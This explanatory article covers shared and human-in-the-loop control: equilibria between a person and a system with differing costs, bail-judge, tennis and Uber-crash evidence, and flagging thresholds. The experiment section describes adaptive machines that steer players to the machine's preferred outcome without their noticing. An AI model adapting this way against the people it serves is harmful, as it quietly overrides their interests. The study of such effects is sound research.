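# Human-in-the-loop control when the person's preferences and costs differ from the system's objective

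## Shared control and how a person's aims can differ from the system's

In human-in-the-loop control, a person's input is part of how an automated system reaches its result. Examples include a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel of a self-steering car and a judge who reads a computed risk score before setting bail. Inoue and Gupta (2018) write in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems* that most engineering work on the subject has dealt with people and machines, such as robots, cooperating on a task. The person and the system may not have the common goal that cooperation suggests. The driver may want more distance from lorries than the lane-keeping software allows, and the judge may worry about press coverage, which the risk score doesn't include.

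The phrase "human in the loop" barely specifies what the person can do. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that a typical definition requires only human input at some level, which they call "practically meaningless". They would rather ask whether the machine acts unless someone stops it, or acts only when someone tells it to.

Shared control is a narrower term for control in which the actions of a person and a system jointly determine the outcome. It dates from the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were working on remote robots for space. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, explains that reliable autonomy was not yet possible there and that signal delays ruled out steering by hand. Some researchers use the term only when the person and system perform a single task through a single input. *Simultaneous Achievement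 of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) gives the example of a steering wheel, through which the driver and system each sense the other's force.

### Objectives, costs and best responses

The system's objective is the quantity its designers built it to maximise or minimise, such as minutes of travel or distance from the centre of the lane. A cost function is a formula that gives each outcome and effort a number, which the person or system tries to keep low. Using one to model drivers doesn't assume that they calculate it in their heads. Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, model human movement as keeping both error and effort low, and they note that such a model can describe behaviour well even when the person is acting automatically.

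A made-up case shows how this works. A driver and a lane-keeping system both push on the steering, and the car ends up *h* + *s* centimetres to the left of the lane's centre, where *h* is the driver's contribution and *s* the system's. The driver would like to sit 30 centimetres to the left. Her cost is

(*h* + *s* − 30)² + *h*²

which is her error squared plus her effort squared. If the system does not push at all, her cost is lowest at *h* = 15. She settles for half of what she wanted, because the rest is not worth the effort. If the system pushes 10 centimetres to the right (*s* = −10), her cost is lowest at *h* = 20, so she works harder and the car sits only 10 centimetres to the left.

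A party's best response is the action that is best for it, given what the other party does. Here the driver's best response is *h* = (30 − *s*)/2. The system's best response follows from its own cost function. A pair of actions that are best responses to each other is an equilibrium.

### Who holds which power

Most cases of shared control fit one of four arrangements, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing and in what she can change if she acts.

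| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Both act at once | The system's action alone moves the outcome | The outcome itself, moment by moment |
| The system proposes, the person decides | No proposal takes effect | Which proposal takes effect, if any |
| The system acts unless stopped | The action goes ahead | Whether the action continues |
| The person labels outputs from which the system learns | Present behaviour continues | Later outputs |

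When the person and the system act at once, their inputs have to be combined. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes blending them with a coefficient α between 0 (full human control) and 1 (full robot control). In the simplest form, the final command is (1 − α) times the person's command plus α times the robot's. At α = 0.7, a driver who steers ten degrees left while the system holds straight gets three degrees left. Whoever sets α therefore has much of the control, and that is often neither the driver nor the software.

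The weights in each cost function matter as much. Jarrassé and colleagues derive each party's role from these weights. Two partners are collaborating if each counts the other's error and effort as well as their own. Reversing the sign of the partner's terms makes them competitors.

A person who makes the final decision has less control if someone else chooses the options. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, illustrate this with a route planner that may offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work back and forth with the driver from the choice of destination onwards. They class the single route as "trivial monitoring" because the driver can only stop the process. When the person actually makes the decision and the software only informs it, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*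 (2026) prefers the term "AI in the loop" and would judge the system by how well the person decides.

A person can stop a system only if they notice the problem in time. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an Uber employee sat at the wheel, in principle able to take over. Chiodo and colleagues report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its programmers had given it no category for a jaywalker, and it misclassified the pedestrian for about the next four seconds. It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. By then the operator had sat for 19 minutes with nothing to do and was looking down, allegedly at a phone.

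Labelling gives the person no control over the system's current output. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025), a person picks the better movement from each pair of recordings. The method fits a scoring function to those choices, and the controller uses that function as its objective. Wilson and colleagues distinguish such learning loops from oversight because they aren't designed to catch a bad decision before the system issues it.

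A mark is any recorded response that a person gives in these arrangements, such as an approval, flag, rating, label, correction or click. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes systems that log each acceptance, modification and rejection and then use the log to improve the model. In these systems, a rejection settles the current case and also changes later proposals, though the person may have only one of those effects in mind.

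Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They sketch versions of one AI agent, with the same model, tools and request, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

### One rejected route

Suppose a navigation app proposes the motorway, and the driver taps "reject" and takes the coast road. This is an override, because she has replaced the system's decision with her own. The log shows only that she rejected the motorway, and there are at least five possible explanations for that.

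A driver may prefer the coast road even though it takes ten minutes longer than her navigation app's route. She and the app have misaligned preferences, meaning that their underlying rankings of outcomes differ. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, regard this as normal in any system with many users. If Alice prefers horror films and Bob prefers comedies, a single recommender has to be misaligned with at least one of them.

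A driver may share a navigation app's objective of arriving as early as possible, but find that the motorway route means an hour among lorries in heavy rain. The app's objective doesn't include the strain on her. Such costs are worth keeping separate from preferences, though economists often combine them, because the two call for different remedies. They are also easy to confuse. In lane keeping, for example, a driver who wants to sit 30 centimetres to the left but minds the effort ends up at 15, and so does a driver who wants 15 and doesn't mind effort at all. The difference shows only when the system pushes back by 10 centimetres, and the first driver slides to 10 while the second stays at 15.

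Blame is probably the best-documented cost of this kind. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who agrees with the designer about how bad each error is. The judge also suffers a personal loss, on top of the harm itself, if the algorithm advised jail, the judge released the defendant, and the defendant then failed to appear.

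Elections offer a rough test of whether such pressures matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after it. Electoral pressure probably explains this change, since a judge's view of justice or knowledge of the cases is unlikely to follow the electoral calendar. A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake that the algorithm had endorsed.

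Tennis offers clearer evidence because where the ball landed can be measured. From 2006 players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check it in front of the crowd. Reversing a wrong "in" call normally settles the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must also decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' initial calls with and without the possibility of review. With review, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 millimetres in. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and the estimates are less precise when the comparison is limited to the same events, but the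 direction of both changes is consistent with officials avoiding wrong "out" calls because they are more awkward to reverse.

The driver may also have rejected the motorway because she has found that a few rejections bring up a wider choice of routes, even though she has no objection to the motorway today. Her marking strategy, the rule by which she decides which mark to give, is then quite different from the one the designers assumed, and the app will record a dislike she does not have. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) considers a related problem, in which a consumer knows that somebody is watching and cares what her choices reveal. Unless the observer assumes something more about that concern, any record of her choices is compatible with any ranking of the goods.

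A person may choose against her own preferences because her thumb slipped or she misread the map. This is noise, random error in how a person or system acts on its own preferences. In an example from Song and colleagues, Alice has a favourite among three routes but a one-in-ten chance of ranking the second-best above it. When that happens, her choice is evidence of a lapse rather than of her taste. Noise does not always average out. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a model of people sharing a movement with a robot underestimated how hard they pushed, probably because it left out the errors that their own unsteadiness kept creating.

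Finally, she may have the same aim as the app but better information, for example because a friend has texted her about a crash on the motorway. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge and the algorithm each have private information. The judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm uses a large database of past cases.

### Whose mistake it is

An override is sometimes a human error. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. Any private information those judges had cannot have helped them much. The finding depends on an agreed standard, though, because the law required the judges to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low.

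Without such a standard, "mistake" has no fixed meaning. Almog and colleagues point out that nobody can call a release decision wrong before saying how to weigh the risks of release against the harms of detention. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, adds that researchers usually see neither the decision-maker's preferences nor the information behind the decision, so they can detect systematic prediction errors only under special conditions, which the paper sets out. The same problem arises in judging whether store managers are wrong to change automated orders.

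When a person and a system disagree, the system's objective may be at fault, because designers optimise what they can measure, which may be a poor stand-in for what the user cares about. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) considers a person who judges a controller by a hidden objective, which may include comfort, mental effort and how safe the ride feels. A simulation can easily produce numbers that correlate with that objective. Where the correlation fails, the controller scores better on those numbers while the ride gets worse, and a passenger who overrides it is correcting for the mismatch.

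A system's objective can also accurately represent someone's aims, but not those of the person sharing control. Inoue and Gupta's examples include power grids whose operators ask households to shift their electricity use. The operator wants a stable grid and the household wants a warm house, so a household that turns the heating back up at peak time may still understand the request. Whether that choice counts as a loss depends largely on whose losses the analyst counts. McLaughlin and Spiess measure welfare by the designer's loss function, which is reasonable if the designer is a court system acting for the public. If the designer were a private lender, a loan officer's leniency towards a customer would count as a loss under the same measure.

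## How two different cost functions settle on one outcome

When a person and a system have different cost functions, the outcome depends on those functions and on who adjusts to whom, and how quickly. A simple game over room temperature can show this, and researchers have tested similar games with human players.

### A game over room temperature

An office has a heating and cooling system with a target temperature. One person works there, and she would like the room 4 degrees warmer than the target. She pushes the temperature up by *h* degrees, say with a fan heater, and the system pushes it by *m* degrees, where a negative *m* means cooling. The room ends up *h* + *m* degrees above the system's target. Her cost is

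(*h* + *m* − 4)² + *h*²

and the system's cost is

(*h* + *m*)² + *m*²

Each cost is error squared plus effort squared, as in the lane-keeping example. The numbers are invented, and the squares mainly keep the algebra short.

Her best response to a fixed *m* is the *h* that minimizes her cost. The derivative of her cost with respect to *h* is 2(*h* + *m* − 4) + 2*h*, which is zero at *h* = (4 − *m*)/2. The same step for the system gives *m* = −*h*/2, so its best response is to cancel half of whatever she does.

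Suppose they take turns, starting with the system idle. She heats by 2 degrees, and the system cools by 1. She then increases her heating to 2.5, the system increases its cooling to 1.25, and she goes up to 2.625. The changes keep shrinking, and their actions converge to *h* = 8/3 and *m* = −4/3. This pair is a Nash equilibrium because neither can lower its own cost by changing its own action alone. Substituting one best response into the other gives the same answer, since *h* = (4 + *h*/2)/2 only when *h* = 8/3. The room settles 1.33 degrees above the system's target. Her cost is (8/3)² + (8/3)², or about 14.2, and the system's is (4/3)² + (4/3)², or about 3.6.

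Much of that effort is wasted, because she is heating while the system cools. If the system did nothing and she heated by only 1.33 degrees, the room would be just as warm, and both would be better off, with her cost at 8.9 and the system's at 1.8. But with the system idle, her best response is to heat by 2 degrees, which leaves the system with a cost of 4, slightly more than when it was cooling against her.

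Choosing *h* and *m* together to minimize the sum of the two costs gives *h* = *m* = 0.8. Both the person and the system now heat, and the room is 1.6 degrees above the target. Her cost is 6.4 and the system's is 3.2. Both costs are lower than at the Nash equilibrium, and the total falls from 17.8 to 9.6.

This solution isn't stable on its own. If she heats by 0.8, the system can cut its cost from 3.2 to 0.32 by cooling by 0.4, and software that minimises this cost function will do so. If the system heats by 0.8, she would rather heat by 1.6, though her incentive to change is weaker than the system's. Keeping both at 0.8 requires changing the game, most simply by having the designer add her cost to the system's objective. The designer then has to choose how much weight to give a unit of her discomfort relative to a unit of the system's cost. Adding the two formulas unchanged weights them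 equally, but the algebra doesn't require that choice.

### What changes when one side anticipates the other

Suppose she notices that the system always cancels half of her heating. Each degree of effort warms the room by only half a degree, so her cost becomes (*h*/2 − 4)² + *h*², which is lowest at *h* = 1.6. The system cools by 0.8, the room settles 0.8 degrees above the system's target, and the costs are 12.8 for her and about 1.3 for the system. This is the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she chooses her heating knowing how the system will respond. Her room is colder than at the Nash equilibrium, but her total cost is lower because she spends less effort on heat that the system would remove.

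Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, reserves the Stackelberg solution for problems in which a leader can enforce a strategy on the others, and the Nash solution for problems in which no player dominates. If the system leads in the temperature game instead, it commits to cooling by 0.8, she heats by 2.4, and the costs are 11.5 for her and 3.2 for the system. Each side prefers leading to the Nash equilibrium but would do better still if the other led, because the leader in this game makes the concession.

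In a Stackelberg equilibrium, only one side anticipates the other's reaction, but it is possible for both to do so. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side acts on a guess about how the other will respond if it changes its own action, and both guesses are correct. In this example, each side guesses that the other will cancel about 38 per cent of any change it makes. She heats by 1.79, the system cools by 0.68, and both do better than at the Nash equilibrium.

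A leader can also commit to a policy, a rule that fixes its action for every action the other side might take. When the leader picks the policy that steers the other side to the leader's preferred outcome, the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. In the office, the system could use the policy *m* = −*h*, which cancels any effect her heating has on the temperature. Her cost is then 16 + *h*², which she minimizes by switching the heater off. The room stays at the system's target, the system's cost is zero and hers is 16.

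The system gets this result without ever doing any cooling. If she did turn on the heater, cancelling it completely would cost the system twice as much as its ordinary best response. The policy works only because the system would follow it despite the higher cost, which a line of code can guarantee.

| Outcome of the temperature game | Person's push | System's push | Degrees above system's target | Person's cost | System's cost |
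|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.67 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Person-led Stackelberg | 1.60 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| System-led Stackelberg | 2.40 | −0.80 | 1.60 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 1.79 | −0.68 | 1.11 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| System-led reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Neither cost function changes from row to row. She has left her heater off in the outcome that costs her the most, so an observer who saw only that the heater was off might wrongly conclude that she was content with the system's target.

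### People playing against an adapting machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which these outcomes fall at different places on a screen, and then checked where people ended up. They ran three experiments with 20 people in each, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Players saw a bar and an instruction to keep it as small as possible by moving a mouse or finger sideways. The position *h* ran from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. The bar's height depended on the player's cost,

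½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

where *m* was the machine's action, which the screen did not show. The machine's own cost was

½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The player's optimum is *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's is *h* = *m* = 0, so the two objectives conflict but are not opposites. The software sometimes swapped left and right between trials, which made it harder for players to memorise a good position. The formulas give the following predictions.

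| Outcome of the screen game | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person-led Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg (the machine's optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In one experiment only the machine's speed changed. The machine used gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers a cost. With this cost function the rule is

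new *m* = *m* − α(*m* − *h*)

so the machine closed a fraction α of the gap between its action and the player's, 60 times a second. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α. At zero, *m* stayed fixed at its Nash value of −0.2. At 0.003 the machine needed between five and six seconds to close most of a gap, at 0.1 about a sixth of a second, and at 1 it copied the player immediately.

Players facing the fixed machine settled near −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. As α rose, their typical position shifted, reaching about +0.2, the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium, against the fastest machine. According to the formulas, this move cuts the player's cost by 44 per cent and leaves the machine's cost unchanged.

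A player trying to keep the bar small nudges the cursor and watches how the bar changes. If *m* stays still, the bar shows the effect of the nudge alone, and the search ends at the best response to that fixed *m*. If *m* copies *h* almost at once, the bar already includes the machine's reaction, so the player is searching along the line *m* = *h* and does not need to know that anything is following her. Her cost on that line is (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. Chasnov and colleagues point out that speed alone wouldn't produce this shift if people followed the slope of their cost with *m* held fixed, because that method stops at the Nash equilibrium whatever the machine's speed. Their simulations reproduced the shift by having the simulated person step more slowly than the machine, so that each comparison of costs included the machine's reaction.

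What the player can see also affects the outcome. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift in versions with two-dimensional actions, with 30 people playing each version. They then gave another 30 people a display with a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, with lighter dots where the player's cost would be lower. The grid was accurate only for the machine's current action, so the lighter dots pointed towards the Nash equilibrium, and these players moved closer to it than people who had seen only their current cost. At one intermediate adaptation speed, the players with the grid also had higher costs, apparently because the display left out the machine's reaction.

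### Machines that learn about the person's reactions

In another experiment, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine estimate how the player reacted to it. The machine began with the policy *m* = *h*. In each pair of trials it played *m* = *Lh* and then *m* = *Lh* + δ, where *L* is the policy's slope and δ a small constant. The change in the player's action divided by the change in the machine's gave an estimate, *R*, of how strongly the player reacted. The machine then switched to the slope that was optimal if the estimate was right,

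new *L* = (1 − 2*R*)/(1 − *R*)

and repeated the process, ten rounds in all. Theory predicts that *L* climbs from 1 to about 1.35 while the player's reaction goes from −0.2 to about −0.54. At that point each side's conjecture matches the other's policy.

The final slopes matched the predicted values within the precision of the test. The players' actions moved from the person-led outcome towards the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium but had not quite reached it after ten rounds. At the predicted endpoint, the player's cost is a quarter lower than at the start, and the machine's is more than double. The machine's estimates were accurate and each update was optimal given the latest estimate, but the updates still raised its cost because each new policy changed the player's reaction that it had just measured.

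The remaining experiment used a simpler update that was much better for the machine. The machine again started from *m* = *h*, but now varied the slope between the two trials of each pair, measured its own cost in both, and moved the slope in the direction that had lowered the cost, without any estimate of what the player wanted. Over ten rounds, the players' actions shifted from the person-led outcome to the machine's optimum at *h* = *m* = 0.

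The key value is *L* = 5/11, at which the machine copies slightly less than half of each movement. Near zero, a small movement to the right directly raises the player's cost by 2/15 for each unit of *h*. It also raises *m*, which lowers her cost by 22/75 for each unit of *m*. When *m* rises by 5/11 for each unit of *h*, this reduction is (22/75) × (5/11) = 2/15 for each unit of *h*. The two effects cancel, so a player testing positions around zero finds that any movement away from it makes the bar taller. She therefore stops at the point the machine's designers prefer, even though she has followed her own instructions correctly.

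This result rests on less data than the experiment on speed. The published figures imply about nine data points, not 20, because in tests of this kind the t value equals the effect size times the square root of the number of data points. The final actions and machine costs did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but the P values (0.06 and 0.07) were close to the usual cut-off, and the final slopes did differ from the predicted value. Repeats support the result, because the machine also steered players to its optimum when it started from a policy of ignoring them (20 people), when the designers moved the optimum to each of nine positions (18 people) and when the player's cost function had a quite different shape (20 people).

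How much the players lost depends on the comparison. Their predicted cost at the machine's optimum, 0.096, is 20 per cent above their cost at the person-led outcome from which that experiment started, but a third below their cost at the Nash equilibrium. A company could therefore truthfully tell users that the new policy gives them a lower cost than a machine that never adapts, even though their cost is higher than with a machine that quickly copies them. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that limits on algorithms may be necessary where machine goals conflict with people's. Their results imply that such limits would have to cover how a system adapts as well as what it optimises, since all three machines had the same cost function.

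The paper also compares these outcomes with the Pareto-optimal ones, in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Of the equilibria reached in the experiments, only the machine's optimum is Pareto-optimal. At the others, another pair of actions would have been better for both, as in the temperature game. Neither fast copying nor careful estimation of the player's reactions leads to such a pair, because each method optimizes for one cost function at a time.

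### A machine with no rival aim

The machine's objective can also be the person's own cost, even when the machine cannot measure it. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) studied this case in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*. The screen again showed players their cost, this time as a circle to keep small, with the formula ½*h*² + ½*m*². The machine observed only the player's actions, without the cost values or the formula, and had to find the pair of actions that minimized the player's cost.

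The algorithm keeps a running guess at that pair. In the simplest version, each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds its action at the current guess for *m*, and the player's choice becomes the new guess for *h*. In the other, the machine's action moves with the player's cursor, so she will keep shifting both actions as long as that lowers her cost. The value where *m* settles becomes the new guess for *m*.

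For example, suppose the best value for both *h* and *m* is 0, and the current guesses are 0 for *h* and 0.6 for *m*. With the two actions linked, the machine plays *m* = *h* + 0.6. The player's cost is lowest at *h* = −0.3, which brings *m* down to 0.3. The next round brings it to 0.15, and the error continues to halve each round. The algorithm only gives her a way to move *m*, which she doesn't directly control, and never calculates her cost function.

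In the experiments, 80 people played the simplest version, ten for each of the machine's eight starting guesses, which were spread around a circle. Three versions with more dimensions were each played by 20 people. In every version, the machine's guesses moved quickly to the player's optimum and the player's cost fell towards zero, closely matching the simulations.

This machine can reach the person's optimum because it has no competing objective. In the office example, the same algorithm would end at *h* = 0 and *m* = 4, with the system heating the room by the full 4 degrees and the person doing nothing. Her cost would be zero, but the system's original cost function would give 32, nine times its cost at the Nash equilibrium. A building manager who pays for the energy would probably not call that a solution. The algorithm shows that a system can serve a person without first inferring her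 preferences, but whether it should serve only her is a separate decision.

*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, 2026) gives conditions under which a helper of this kind is certain to succeed. The hidden cost must be smooth, and away from its minimum it must slope enough for the search to keep making progress. The directions in which the helper ties its action to the other party's must also meet a condition. If all of these hold, the expected excess cost shrinks by a constant factor each round. When the other party's behaviour is noisy, the excess shrinks only to a certain level. A helper that responds more strongly learns faster but amplifies the noise, so designers must trade speed against accuracy.

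Sharing an objective doesn't remove every difficulty, even in theory. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person and an assistant who receive the same reward, but only the person knows what she currently wants. The assistant sees her action and, afterwards, the reward. Her actions both earn reward directly and give the assistant information about what she wants, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other.

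The paper gives learning rules for both sides under which their total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better share, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. In the general version, halving the average shortfall per round from that 63 per cent takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two sides agree on a code beforehand.

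In this method, the person changes her policy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly, much like the arrangement that favoured people in the screen game. But its guarantee applies to a person who follows the prescribed learning rule, and hardly any real user would. It also assumes that her preferences may change, but not in response to the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn when its actions do affect the person's preferences.

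### From a displayed cost to a person's own preferences

In all the screen games, the experimenters chose the cost function and showed players its value many times a second. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation of their 2025 study, but defend it as the cleanest way to test the algorithm because it removes any doubt about what the players are trying to minimise. It also means that the experiments reveal little about what people do when the preferences are their own. Chasnov and colleagues paid their players a flat two dollars, so the players gained nothing from a small bar except the satisfaction of following the instructions. They still landed close to the predicted points, which suggests that people are good at this kind of search when the feedback is immediate.

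*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) provides evidence from an experiment in which people could feel the cost. Two people sat side by side, each holding the handle of a robotic device, and moved towards a target against a simulated spring. The stiffness of each player's spring depended on where both players steered. The researchers set the stiffness to match a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. The players saw no numbers on a screen and had to learn the pattern by feel.

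All eight pairs tended strongly towards the Nash solution, in which both players defect and face stiffer springs than necessary. Eight other people each played both roles at once, one with each hand, and mostly found the cooperative solution. The task was the same, so the pairs' extra effort apparently came from two people each minimising their own.

A second game, in which two players jointly pulled a virtual mass, gave the same result on average, although individual games varied a good deal. Pairs tended to pull at right angles, each along the one direction that mattered to them, while single players pulled along the diagonal with both hands. For a target equally far along both directions, pulling at right angles stretches each player's spring about 41 per cent further than necessary, a waste of effort similar to that in the temperature game.

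These results make it more likely that the Nash prediction holds for felt costs, at least in quick physical tasks. They don't show that people would respond to an adapting machine as they did to a bar on a screen, since the partners were human and could not see each other's hands. The results also leave open what happens when people think a choice over. Braun and colleagues note that players cooperate almost half the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which has two explicit options, but hardly cooperated in the motor version.

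Walking with a powered exoskeleton is probably the best available test. People tend to walk in a way that saves energy, and researchers can measure that energy from their breathing, so energy use is a natural cost to check an algorithm against. Somebody still has to decide which cost counts. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work that tuned assistance to estimated energy use, muscle activity or the settings that wearers picked in repeated comparisons. These can differ, since a wearer may prefer a setting that feels steadier though it uses more energy. An algorithm that uses only her movements will find the minimum of whatever drives them, which may not be what she would choose if asked.

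Slow feedback is a further problem in the office. To lead the system as the screen players did, the worker would have to try a setting, wait for the system to respond and compare the result with how she felt before. On the screen this takes a second or two. If the room needs an hour to warm up and the system adjusts overnight, she is comparing this afternoon's comfort with yesterday's, in different clothes and different weather. She may never detect that the system cancels half of her heating. People had an advantage with the fast machine only because they could feel its reactions while they searched, so we shouldn't expect the same effect from a thermostat with a quick algorithm and a slow radiator.

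People also reason less well in harder games. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) found that people's ability to respond optimally, and to reason about what others will do, depends heavily on how complex the game is. The screen game was easy by comparison, with a median mental demand rating of −5 on a scale from −10 to 10. Isa and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that real settings may involve many more actions and costs that nobody can observe. Some robots now estimate a person's cost during the interaction. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, the estimates for one typical participant levelled off after about 20 seconds.

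Speed and commitment seem likely to change outcomes outside the laboratory too, even when both cost functions stay the same. The exact resting points are much less likely to carry over, and the steering result in particular depends on how little the players could do. They could only move a cursor along a line for a few minutes, against a machine whose actions they could not see. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person could in principle respond with policies of her own, and the machine could then respond to those, with no obvious end, though they did not observe this. An office worker whose heater never makes any difference also has cruder options that the cost functions leave out, such as opening the vent, putting a warm lamp beside the temperature sensor or complaining to the building manager.

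## When a person accepts, flags or overrides a proposal

The driver and the office worker in the earlier examples could adjust how hard they pushed. Someone reviewing a system's proposals can usually only accept or flag each one, and can't be sure whether it is faulty. The better choice depends on how likely a fault is and how bad each kind of mistake would be for the reviewer.

### The flagging rule

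Suppose an insurer's software drafts replies to customers, and a clerk either approves each draft or flags it for a colleague to rewrite. The clerk can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, which means flagging a sound draft, and a miss, which means approving a faulty one. Let *p* be the probability that the draft is faulty, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. On average, flagging costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm) and approving costs *p* × *C*(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

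*p* > *C*(false alarm) / [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)]

The right-hand side is the clerk's threshold. The same rule covers overrides, where a false alarm means replacing a sound decision.

The software's designers give a false alarm a weight of 1, because it wastes a colleague's time, and a miss a weight of 9, because it can lead to a wrong payment or a complaint. Their threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. One clerk, Ruth, uses the same weights. Another clerk, Omar, has a manager who grumbles about needless flags, while customers' complaints go to a different department. He gives a false alarm a weight of 3 and a miss a weight of 2, so his threshold is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

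Ruth and Omar agree about drafts with a fault probability below 0.1 or above 0.6. Between those values, Ruth flags and Omar approves. At *p* = 0.3, approving costs Omar 0.6 on average and flagging costs him 2.1, so he is right to approve by his own costs. The designers' average costs are 2.7 for approving and 0.7 for flagging. Each approval in this range costs the designers an extra 10 × (*p* − 0.1) on average, which rises from almost nothing just above *p* = 0.1 to nearly 5 just below *p* = 0.6.

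Omar and Ruth agree on how likely a fault is, so Omar has not misjudged these drafts. Better information would still help indirectly by leaving fewer drafts in the middle range.

Dominitz and Manski (2025) give a general version of the rule that also includes the value of correct decisions in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. They trace it to medical papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. Medical thresholds can be very low. One American guideline suggests considering preventive drugs when the five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 per cent. As a cost-based threshold, that figure implies that failing to treat someone who would develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating someone who would not. A patient who dreads the side effects could reasonably set a higher threshold.

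If the software shows a correct probability for each draft, Ruth and Omar can each apply their own threshold without its designers knowing either one. Dominitz and Manski show that this division of labour makes decisions no worse when the probabilities are correct, whatever the decider's costs. When the prediction model is wrong, choosing the model and the threshold together sometimes does better. But a wrong probability doesn't always change the decision. If the software reports 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5, both clerks still make the right decision by their own costs. If it reports 0.08 when the true probability is 0.12, the error is smaller, but it leads Ruth to approve a draft she should flag.

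### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, uses separate measures for how well reviewers can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they flag outputs. It treats a reviewer's impression of each output as a number that tends to be higher for faulty outputs and follows a bell curve within each group. Sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, so a reviewer with a sensitivity of zero does no better than guessing.

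The response criterion, or β, is the strength of evidence at which a reviewer starts to flag. A likelihood ratio measures that strength: it is the probability of the reviewer's impression if the output is faulty, divided by its probability if the output is sound. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

β = [(1 − *P*)/*P*] × [*C*(false alarm)/*C*(miss)]

where *P* is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty. This is the flagging rule in another form. Multiplying the odds of a fault before reading by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after reading, and the reviewer should flag when those odds exceed *C*(false alarm)/*C*(miss).

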